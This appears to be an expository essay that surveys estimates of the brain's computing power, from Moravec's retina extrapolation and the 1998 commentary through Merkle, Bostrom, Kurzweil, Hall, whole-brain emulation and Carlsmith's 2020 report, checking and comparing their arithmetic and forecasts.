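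The estimate at least did not depend on the match, since Moravec (1998) derived the same 100 million MIPS in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* without mentioning chess. In *Rise of the Robots* he also described a result that would refute his belief that sufficient power leads to human abilities. If some human or animal skill still eluded robots once their computers had enough power to match the whole brain, brains would have something that computers lack. That result would not correct the figure of 100 million MIPS, because the missing skill might need a better program or simply more speed.

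Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the 1998 commentary, argued from Deep Blue that the hardware for human-level AI already existed. He guessed that a $20 programmable logic chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's chess chips. Anyone could then add 256 of them to a high-end desktop computer for less than $6,000 and reprogram them for tasks other than chess. By Moravec's figures, one such machine would have only a thirtieth of the necessary power, so the chips would cost closer to $180,000. They would also deliver that power only on problems that suited them, as Deep Blue's chips did. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helps but thought the advantage might not last. He noted that Motorola was leaving the hardware modem business because ordinary processors had become fast enough to do the job in software.

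### Whether the retina is typical

Sandberg thought the estimates "fairly robust" overall, but he questioned the choice of the retina. He pointed out that it is highly optimised and repetitive, so it may be a poor sample of the brain. It also has to be flat to work, which puts its cells farther apart. The cortex, a dense three-dimensional network, could have significantly more computing power for its size.

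Moravec granted that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he had convincing programs to compare it with. Evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average nerve tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin and transparent. That would make his estimate for the brain too high. But evolution had more freedom in tissue that did not need to be transparent and may have found better designs there, which would make the estimate too low. His reply leaves the size of the possible error open. The retina was the only part of the brain whose computing power he could estimate, so he had no second sample to show how much computing varies from one kind of tissue to another.

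Sandberg then objected to scaling by volume. He put the brain at 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons, which makes it 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina with its 10⁸. He concluded that Moravec's figure "may be one or two orders of magnitude too small". The correction runs in the opposite direction:

1,000 × 1,000 MIPS = 10⁶ MIPS

10,000 × 1,000 MIPS = 10⁷ MIPS

Both results are below Moravec's 10⁸ MIPS, so by Sandberg's reasoning the figure was 10 to 100 times too large. In his reply, Moravec did not mention the slip but defended volume as the better measure, using the argument about one large neuron and two small ones.

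### Cortical columns and microtubules

Sandberg also offered a mechanistic estimate of his own, based on the idea that the cortex consists of columns of about 100 neurons, each column representing a single state or unit of thought. He started from 30 billion cortical cells and took the number of columns as around 10⁸. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are

10⁸ × 10⁸ × 0.01 = 10¹⁴ links.

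At 100 spikes per second, the links carry 10¹⁶ signals per second. Sandberg allowed one instruction per signal, which he thought reasonable on dedicated hardware, and arrived at 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Thirty billion cells in groups of 100 make 3 × 10⁸ columns. The number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, so using this figure instead of rounding it to 10⁸ raises the answer ninefold. The firing rate, which neither man had measured, has an even larger effect. Lowering it from 100 spikes per second to one cuts the requirement for the same 10¹⁴ links by a factor of 100, to 10⁸ MIPS, which is exactly what Moravec got from the retina.

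Moravec rejected this estimate, as he did other counts of neural switching. He added that the brain's methods are limited because it has to work with shallow masses of very slow components. A robot with a fast processor can use other methods, and he thought control programs specialised for their situation were much better for robots than neural networks. If he was right, an estimate that counts every signal overstates the computing power a good program needs. Sandberg ended his comments by asking how much algorithms matter, and Moravec did not answer directly. The question also affects the retina estimate, since the programs Moravec knew used 100 instructions per detection, and a better program might need fewer.

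Paul Hughes, another commentator, asked why Moravec treated a neuron as a simple on-off switch. Each neuron has an elaborate internal skeleton that includes microtubules, tiny tubes of protein. Hughes wrote that if microtubules take part in computation, the estimates of speed and memory would have to rise at least a hundredfold.

Moravec replied that his comparison started from what the whole retina does, not from neurons, and that a computer of 1,000 MIPS could do a similar job with a million-pixel image. The computer only has to produce the same results, whatever goes on inside the cells, so he argued that the method covers every mechanism that matters "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects". Later models of the retina have tested that condition. Duch defended Moravec on this point and saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything. He said that they occur in all cells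 with a nucleus, so they cannot explain why minds depend on brains, and that a well-tested set of equations already described the behaviour of single neurons without them. He suggested that anyone who believed microtubules compute should first explain the behaviour of the paramecium, a single-celled organism.

This answer works well for the retina. If the list of the retina's results is complete, no discovery about the insides of cells would change a functional estimate. The answer works less well for the whole brain, because scaling up assumes that the rest of the brain does the same amount of computing per gram. If neurons elsewhere had a mechanism that retinal neurons lack or hardly use, the estimate would miss it, though Hughes offered no evidence of one.

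Moravec's figure is for programs that imitate groups of neurons. In *Ripples and Puddles* he wrote that following each neuron separately would need more computing, "maybe a lot". Working at the finer scale rules out many efficient shortcuts, but it makes the program easier to work out, since the programmer can copy the brain's parts without knowing what groups of them do. The estimate of 100 million MIPS therefore applies only if programmers already understand what each group of neurons does, and for most of the brain nobody did.

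### How the dates moved

Moravec gave dates for all these figures, some for affordable hardware and others for machines that could do what people do. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected "human equivalence" within forty years, but readers still disagree about whether he meant the hardware or a finished machine. Where he gave an interval instead of a year, the table adds that interval to the date of writing.

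| Date of writing | Computing power for a human equivalent | Machines with human abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10 TRIPS in a supercomputer before 2010, and for $1,000 by 2030 | by 2028, on one reading |
| 1991 | by 2041 | 2030–2040 |
| 1995 | – | 2040 |
| 1998 | 100 TRIPS in home computers before 2030 | by about 2048 |
| 2000 | 2020–2030 | – |
| 2004 | 100 TRIPS for $1,000 by about 2030 | – |
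| 2008 | 2028–2038 | by 2040 |

The 1995 entry comes from *Superhumanism* (Platt 1995), an interview in which Moravec also expected universal robots by 2010 and conscious machines by 2030. His forecasts were not entirely consistent. In the 1998 commentary he spoke of "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020", well before the dates he gave elsewhere. In 2004 he remembered the 1988 forecast as 10 TRIPS in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, ten times the price in the book.

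Moravec's date for a cheap computer that met the requirement stayed near 2030 even though the requirement rose tenfold in 1998. He explained that prices had started to fall faster. In 1991 he assumed a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, so a tenfold increase in the requirement would have meant a delay of almost seven years. By 1998 computers were improving a thousandfold every ten years, and the same increase meant a delay of only a little over three. His forecast also left some room for a slowdown. AI programs had about 500 MIPS in 1998 and needed 200,000 times as much, which would take between 17 and 18 doublings. They would get there in about 2016 at one doubling a year, in 2024 at one every 18 months, and in 2033 at one every two years.

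Moravec set his threshold at a "brain" costing about $1,000 because he did not expect anyone to use a supercomputer to imitate one person while ordinary people were plentiful and cheap. David Villa, another of the 1998 commentators, suggested that $20 million would be worth spending just to prove that human-level AI was possible, and that slightly more might produce machines able to improve themselves. Moravec thought the true cost would be hundreds of millions and that nobody in power saw enough need for it. He added that computing power grows only in proportion to spending, but exponentially with time.

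Moravec's forecast for the nearest milestone changed least. In 1991 he predicted that the first generation of universal robots, with the brainpower of a reptile, would arrive between 2000 and 2010. In 1998 he expected robots to see and move as well as a lizard by 2010, and he gave the same year in 2000 and 2008. In the 2008 article he also estimated that personal computers would take 20 or 30 years to become 10,000 times faster. That is one doubling every 18 to 27 months, slower than the yearly doubling of the 1990s.

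Moravec published little after that. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he told an interviewer in April 2026 that AI was broadly on the course he had predicted, though he had not expected neural networks to get it there. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list written for the interview, the essayist Gwern asks whether Moravec would still extrapolate from the retina or would now start from the computing, data and algorithms used in training.

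## 1989 to 2008: estimates from neurons, synapses and energy

The retina estimate works only for tissue whose function somebody knows how to program. Other authors avoided that problem by counting the brain's parts and estimating how much computation each one performs, as Moravec had done in 1976 when he treated neurons as switches. From 1989 on, most of them counted synapses instead of neurons, because a spike has a separate effect at every synapse it reaches and a program that imitates the network has to compute each effect.

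### The formula

Estimates of this kind multiply three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × average firing rate × operations per signal.

The firing rate is the number of spikes that reach a typical synapse each second. Operations per signal is the price of handling one arrival. The simplest program adds the synapse's weight to a running total for the receiving neuron, which takes one operation. A program that also follows how voltages interact inside the dendrites needs many more. Low and high inputs, all of them within the range that authors have used or defended, give very different answers:

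| Inputs | Synapses | Signals per second at each | Operations per signal | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁴ |
| High | 10¹⁵ | 100 | 1,000 | 10²⁰ |

The estimates differ by a factor of a million. Better anatomical studies could settle the number of synapses, and better recordings could settle the firing rate. The number of computer operations needed to match one signal is harder to determine, because it depends on how much of the activity inside a neuron matters to thinking, which can't be learned by counting synapses or signals.

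The formula also leaves out work that continues when no spikes arrive. Many simulations update every neuron at fixed intervals. With 10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 updates a second and 10 operations per update, these updates alone take 10¹⁵ operations per second, ten times the low estimate.

### Merkle's energy limit

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, thought that neither MIPS nor megaflops quite suited the brain and proposed counting synapse operations instead. He assumed 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving about 10 impulses a second, which gives 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second. He then looked for a limit set by the brain's energy supply.

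A fatty sheath called myelin insulates many axons, with a gap about every millimetre. An impulse jumps from gap to gap, and at each jump the membrane discharges and recharges like a small capacitor. Merkle estimated the capacitance at 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts, so one jump uses

½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

The brain consumes about 25 watts, and he allowed 10 of them for useful computation. Ten watts can power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

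To convert jumps into synapse operations, he needed the average distance between synapses. Textbooks did not normally give this distance, so he estimated it from vision. A person can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second, and a signal takes about a millisecond to cross a synapse, so it can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That gives one synapse per millimetre, which leads to an estimate of about 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second.

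The weak point of the estimate is the distance between synapses. Merkle counted the synapses that a signal crosses one after another, but an axon also branches and delivers the same spike to many synapses at once. If those synapses are less than a millimetre apart, the same energy supports more synapse operations. But axons without myelin use more energy per millimetre than he assumed, which would lower the limit. He thought his limit on jumps was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

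Even a rough energy limit is a useful check on firing rates. Merkle's limit, shared among 10¹⁵ synapses, allows each only two signals a second, fewer than the ten he had assumed. At 100 signals a second, the same synapses would need 500 watts for their impulses alone.

His final range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. It extends so low because he also scaled up from the retina by neuron count, which gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴. That estimate spans a wide range because he used figures of 10¹⁰ to 10¹² for the number of neurons in the brain. With 86 billion neurons, his calculation gives about 10¹³.

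Merkle also suggested measuring the total distance that all nerve impulses travel each second, because moving signals around limits both brains and chips. AI Impacts (2015) made a related comparison using traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a supercomputer can follow connections in a network. It estimated the brain at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Computers perform about 500 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If brains have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication, which AI Impacts had not investigated, the estimate corresponds to roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

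### Bostrom's upper and lower bounds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the synapse count as an upper bound. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at each synapse, and 5 bits of information in each signal:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

He gave the result as 10¹⁷ operations per second. The factor of 5 is in bits, so the calculation assumes that handling one bit takes one operation.

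Bostrom thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems highly redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to be distinguishable from noise, and a computer would not need that duplication. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower bound. He saw no reason to think the retina is more redundant than the cortex. If anything, he expected the cortex to be more redundant, which would make even this figure too high.

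He also considered the exact timing of a neuron's inputs, which can affect whether it fires. Tracking them to the millisecond would multiply an unoptimised estimate by ten. He didn't raise his estimate because the other numbers he had used already seemed too high.

From these bounds he calculated that the fastest supercomputers would be powerful enough between 2004 and 2008 if the requirement was 10¹⁴ operations per second, and between 2015 and 2024 if it was 10¹⁷. The earlier prediction was accurate. In a postscript of October 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The lack of a breakthrough is only weak evidence against the lower bound, because he had expected AI researchers to get such machines up to ten years later and had assumed that neuroscience would by then show them what to program.

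### Kurzweil's changing figure

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who became the best-known forecaster of human-level AI, used both methods. In 1999 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He called this estimate conservatively high.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil relied mainly on functional estimates. Besides Moravec's 10¹⁴ from the retina, he used the work of Lloyd Watts, who had written software that locates and separates sounds. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations per second. The parts of the auditory cortex responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 1,000 times as much, or 10¹⁴. Because 0.1% is a minimum, the multiplier is at most 1,000. But if those regions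 also do other work, matching them would take more than 10¹¹ calculations per second.

His other example was a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum. It took 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, so simulating 10¹¹ neurons at the same rate would take 10¹⁵. The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons but little of its weight, so the sample is typical only if one scales by neuron count.

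Kurzweil took the agreement between these results as support for the method. It is some support, because the results come from different kinds of tissue, but they all depend on the assumption that the rest of the brain resembles the sample. He then raised the figure to 10¹⁶ to be conservative. In *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), he expected that much computing to cost $1,000 by around 2020 and said "the controversy is focused on the algorithms".

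He thought that copying a particular person's mind might require a program to simulate individual neurons and their parts. For that he counted 10¹⁴ connections, each with a reset time of five milliseconds, or 200 signals a second. He allowed 1,000 calculations per signal for the complicated interactions in the dendrites, which gives a total of about 10¹⁹ calculations a second. But the reset time sets a connection's maximum rate, not its average. By Merkle's figure for the energy of an impulse, running every connection at that maximum would take about 100 watts.

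His memory estimates are even further apart. He wrote that an expert knows about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge, such as the board positions a chess master recognises. If professional knowledge is 1% of what a person knows, the total is 10⁷ chunks. He put each chunk at a million bits, based on his experience of building expert systems and pattern recognisers, which gives 10¹³ bits, or 1.25 million megabytes. That is about an eightieth of Moravec's 1998 figure. His other estimate allows 10,000 bits for each of 10¹⁴ connections, which gives 10¹⁸ bits. It is 100,000 times larger because it measures the storage needed to describe the brain's connections rather than the person's knowledge.

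Kurzweil did not think his forecasts depended on a precise estimate, because if computers improve fast enough, an estimate a thousand times too low delays the result by only about eight years. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, reports that he had lowered his own figure to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's. According to the review, his fallback in the book is that if 10¹⁴ proves too little, computers will soon be able to simulate the protein activity in every neuron. Discussing the book on the radio programme Science Friday, Kurzweil recalled having figured on "about a trillion calculations per second", or 10¹², which is lower than any of these estimates.

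### Hall's logarithmic scale

To compare such figures, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall rated machines in his 2007 book *Beyond AI* by the power of ten in their operations per second, so a computer that does 10¹¹ is rated 11. Adding ratings is equivalent to multiplying the underlying numbers, so for the brain he added 11 for up to 100 billion neurons, 4 for up to 10,000 connections each, and 2 for up to 100 spikes a second, which gives 17. He lowered this to 16 because all the inputs were maximums and the brain does not run at full capacity all the time. The passage appears in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP* (human equivalent processing power).

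| Machine or estimate | Rating |
|---|---|
| Person calculating with pencil and paper | about −2 |
| ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s | 3.7 |
| Image processing in the retina, from Moravec | 9 |
| Best personal computers of 2007 ("Minsky HEPP") | 11 |
| Deep Blue, playing chess | 12.5 |
| "Moravec HEPP" | 13.5 |
| Blue Gene supercomputer | over 14 |
| "Kurzweil HEPP" | 16 |

The names on Hall's estimates are slightly misleading. His Moravec figure, 13.5, is the average of Moravec's estimates of 13 and 14. For the Minsky figure, he used the speed of a good personal computer, because Minsky kept insisting that existing machines were fast enough. Minsky's own guess in 1990 was ten billion operations per second, a rating of 10.

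Hall preferred the Moravec figure and expected a $1,000 machine of that power around 2020. Two years later he wrote that he had not accounted for graphics processors, which already offered about two trillion operations per second for some $500. About 16 of them, costing $8,000, would provide 10¹³·⁵ operations per second. He said he would be happy to try to implement an AI on such hardware, as far as raw speed was concerned. His cut in the exponent from 17 to 16 was cautious, given his reasons for it. With 1,000 connections per neuron and one spike a second, the exponents add up to 11 + 3 + 0 = 14.

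### Why the counts come out higher than Moravec's

Much of the difference comes from the firing rate. The table works out each count with its author's own inputs and then again at one signal per second:

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second | Operations per signal | Result | Result at 1 signal per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
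| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2005, neuron by neuron | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Hall, 2007, before his reduction | 10¹⁵ | 100 | 1 | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ |

At the lower rate, every count except Kurzweil's detailed one is within a factor of 25 of Moravec's 10¹⁴. None of these authors gave strong evidence that a typical synapse receives 10 or more signals a second, and Merkle's own energy limit suggests fewer.

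The remaining difference comes from the method, because a program that does the job of a thousand neurons need not simulate any of them. Both methods can be applied to the retina, which shows how much their results can differ. If each of its 100 million neurons has 50 synapses that each receive 10 signals a second, counting one operation per signal gives 5 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. Moravec estimates that a program detecting the same edges and movements needs 10⁹, a fiftieth as many. The numbers of synapses and signals are only assumptions, but larger ones would widen the gap.

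In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec objected that counting measures activity, not useful computation. For example, while a person adds one digit, the brain still performs 10¹⁶ operations per second by a synapse count. Merkle's article makes the kind of comparison Moravec distrusted when it predicts that a desktop computer performing 10²⁵ gate operations per second could have the abilities of a billion to a trillion people. Dividing 10²⁵ by 10¹⁶ and by 10¹³ gives these figures. But a gate operation is one logic element switching, which is only a small part of an addition.

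Moravec's approach depends on having efficient programs, and Bostrom accepted in 1998 that too little was known about the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex, to replace groups of 1,000 neurons with something that needs less computing power. He hoped that neuroscience would supply the knowledge within about fifteen years. He also saw that researchers might find these shortcuts only by studying a complete working brain model, which they would first have to build without them. The shortcuts would then come too late to help produce human-level AI, and the first such machine would need computing power closer to the estimate based on synapses. Moravec's lower figure applies if engineers can find good programs piece by piece, as they did for edge detection.

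### Emulating a whole brain

Some researchers want to copy a brain's workings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, and an emulation only if it also reproduces the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Its example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which could convincingly imitate the person's style and opinions but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

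For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, also forecast the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy the computing that an emulation needs. They used one trend for ordinary computers and another for supercomputers. AI Impacts quotes these figures from their roadmap:

| What the program follows | FLOP/s | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
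|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes in a network of simplified neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical state of each section of each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemical reactions of the cell's metabolism as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

Even for simplified neurons, the roadmap's estimate is ten times Bostrom's 1998 upper bound. The roadmap's predicted years depend heavily on which trend in the cost of computing is used. Computing becomes ten times cheaper about every three and a half years on the supercomputer trend and about every six and a half on the other. The supercomputer trend, the more optimistic of the two, has not held. Frontier, which in 2022 became the first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard benchmark, cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

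Another estimate for detailed neurons comes from Blue Brain, a project launched in 2005 by the Swiss university EPFL and IBM. It aimed to simulate a column of 10,000 neocortical neurons, including the channels that let charged atoms through their membranes, on a machine of 2.28 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom scaled this up to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. At Blue Brain's 2.28 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per neuron, his figure covers only about 9 billion neurons. The cortex's 16 billion would need nearly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and all 86 billion in the brain about 2 × 10²⁰. Even the largest of these figures is a fiftieth of the roadmap's 10²² for a similar level of detail, so the computing power an emulation needs is uncertain even after the level of detail is chosen.

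Memory has turned out to matter more than Bostrom expected. In 1998 he argued that processing speed would be the bottleneck. He assumed, like Moravec, that computers would have one byte of memory for each operation per second, whereas a synapse needed perhaps one byte and handled 100 signals a second. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory capacity and the speed of the connections between chips, rather than raw processing power, are now the main hardware limits for brains the size of a mammal's.

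At one byte each, Bostrom's 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses would need 500 million megabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80,000 megabytes, so storing the synapses would take 6,250 chips. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so together they would supply about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 25 times the speed in his calculation. The old ratio of memory to speed does not hold for chips like these, since the H100 has less than a ten-thousandth of a byte for each operation per second.

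A lack of data limits brain simulations more fundamentally than hardware does. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have used large clusters of graphics processors to run simplified simulations approaching the scale of the human brain. They have also mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains, and a single graphics processor can simulate a nervous system of that size. But no method can yet record the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and wiring diagrams mostly omit the molecular details that determine how strongly one cell affects another.

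Researchers also disagree about which details a faithful copy of the brain needs. It might have to include glia (brain cells other than neurons) or the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and each addition would increase the computing needed per signal. Zanichelli and colleagues propose settling the question with experiments on worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. Their nervous systems are small enough for researchers to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animal and test which of these data a working copy can do without.

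## 2020 to 2026: Carlsmith's four methods and how his figure has been used

Carlsmith's report came about because Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people do. Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers and later a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested some ways to reason about this from the brain. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He made mechanistic and functional estimates, as earlier authors had, and added two less common methods. One uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on its computation, and the other compares how much information brains and computers can move.

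### A budget for each signal

The mechanistic estimate is based on the idea that events inside a cell affect what a person can do only if they change the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a program that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest. Carlsmith therefore adds up the computation needed to simulate ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and any other ways brain cells influence one another.

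For ordinary signalling he multiplies synapses by firing rate by operations per signal, but with a much lower firing rate than most earlier authors. His main evidence is energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex can afford an average of only 0.16 spikes per second, and that 1.8 per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings suggest higher rates, but they may favour active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second:

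(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second.

He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. The lower figure covers only adding the synapse's weight. The upper one is more than enough for the 40 operations that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates it takes to follow how a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

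A program must also work out when each neuron fires. Since synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, this step might seem cheap. But Carlsmith charges for a synapse only when a spike arrives, while most programs recalculate every neuron at short, fixed intervals, and the extra calculations make up the difference:

| Model of the neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
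|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 | 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the currents through the membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith thinks that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations probably include more detail than a program needs, so he uses them for the top of his range.

He gives learning the same 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Some of the physical changes involved are slow. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5% of the spines on dendrites appear or vanish in two weeks, so a program could use a lot of computation on each change without adding much to the total. Other forms of signalling, such as chemicals that spread between cells, are mostly slower, less precise or less common than spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but one study estimates that a non-neuronal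 cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. He concludes that none of this would raise the total much.

The separate budgets match so well because Carlsmith did not work them out independently. He explains that he began with one operation per signal and then noted that allowing 10 to 100 times as many would cover the other items. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few choices. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, even one operation per update would bring the total to 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

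He nevertheless finds the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive, and he illustrates one of them with Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor that sold for about $10,000. The chip has 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second, so someone who did not know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴, or 200,000 times fewer. Counting spikes could overstate what the brain does in the same way, as Moravec had objected. Recordings provide some direct evidence for this, suggesting that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons.

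But a count of parts can also be too low if the model leaves out something essential. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers had mapped their connections by 1986, yet in 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith does not think a lack of computing power was the main obstacle.

### Better models of the retina

Moravec's figure of 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina covers only detecting edges and movement. The retina can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash does not arrive, adjust to changes in brightness, and suppress its output while the eye jumps.

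Neural networks provide another way to estimate the computing power required. Researchers show images to a retina in a dish and record the spikes of its ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. They then train a network to predict those spikes. Carlsmith considers two such networks.

Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network to predict the responses of salamander retinas. Its predictions for natural images had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with about 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. The network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to predict one cell's output for one second. Because the cells share most of this computation, predicting 2,500 cells takes only slightly more, or about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, a million cells, one for each fibre of the human optic nerve, would need 10¹³ FLOP/s.

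Eleanor Batty and colleagues (2017) used recordings from primates and a network that carries information from one moment to the next. The network captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. Carlsmith calculates that it uses about 10⁵ FLOP for each 0.83-millisecond step, or 10⁸ FLOP/s. He is unsure how many cells could share that computation, so he assigns all of it to one cell and gets 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina.

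These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. The table scales all three up to the whole brain:

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the salamander network's 10¹³ | From the primate network's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³–10⁴ | 10¹²–10¹³ | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³–10⁵ | 4 × 10¹²–10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶–10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷–10¹⁹ |
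| Synapses | 10⁵–10⁶ | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹–10²⁰ |

Multiplying the networks' computation by Moravec's ratio of 100,000 gives between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the brain, compared with his estimate of 100 TRIPS. His ratio may be too high, because Sarpeshkar puts the retina's weight at 0.4 grams, 20 times Moravec's figure for its circuitry alone. Scaling Moravec's retina estimate by that weight gives 4 TRIPS for the brain.

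Carlsmith takes the networks as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One reason is that the results depend heavily on how many cells the computation is divided among. If he had divided the salamander network's computation among about ten cells, as many as a typical experiment records, he would have got 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the retina instead of 10¹³. The sizes of the networks also reflect their designers' choices, and nobody has shown that smaller ones would fail. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts colour photographs into a thousand categories, also has to detect edges, among much else. At ten pictures a second it uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network needs for a black-and-white image with a twentieth as many pixels.

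The networks also predict the spikes of particular cells, whereas the program that Moravec imagined only had to extract the same information from the image. Moravec's question is more relevant to matching human performance, even though his list of the retina's functions was too short. If the missing functions needed nine times as much computing power as detecting edges and movement, his figure for the brain would rise to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith would be surprised if they needed 10,000 or 100,000 times as much, provided that Moravec was right about edges and movement. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's robot vision figures to be accurate.

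Extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain remains a problem whichever figure is right. The retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain, its connections are sparser, and its signals run mostly in one direction. Carlsmith is especially concerned about learning, because it could make the true figure for the brain higher.

### A guess from the visual cortex

Networks like EfficientNet-B2 also allow a functional estimate from the visual cortex. Some of these networks predict the activity of its neurons about as well as any other model. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a summary of the longer work, compares EfficientNet-B2's 10¹⁰ FLOP/s with the share of the brain that might be doing the same job.

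He needs two numbers that nobody has measured. One is how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes into classifying images. The other is how much more computing the program would need to classify them as well as people do. He calls his values "very made-up". In the middle case, classification takes up 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and a program as good as a person needs 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2:

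10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

| Case | Share of the whole brain | Increase to reach human level | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1–1% | 10 times | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 0.01–0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

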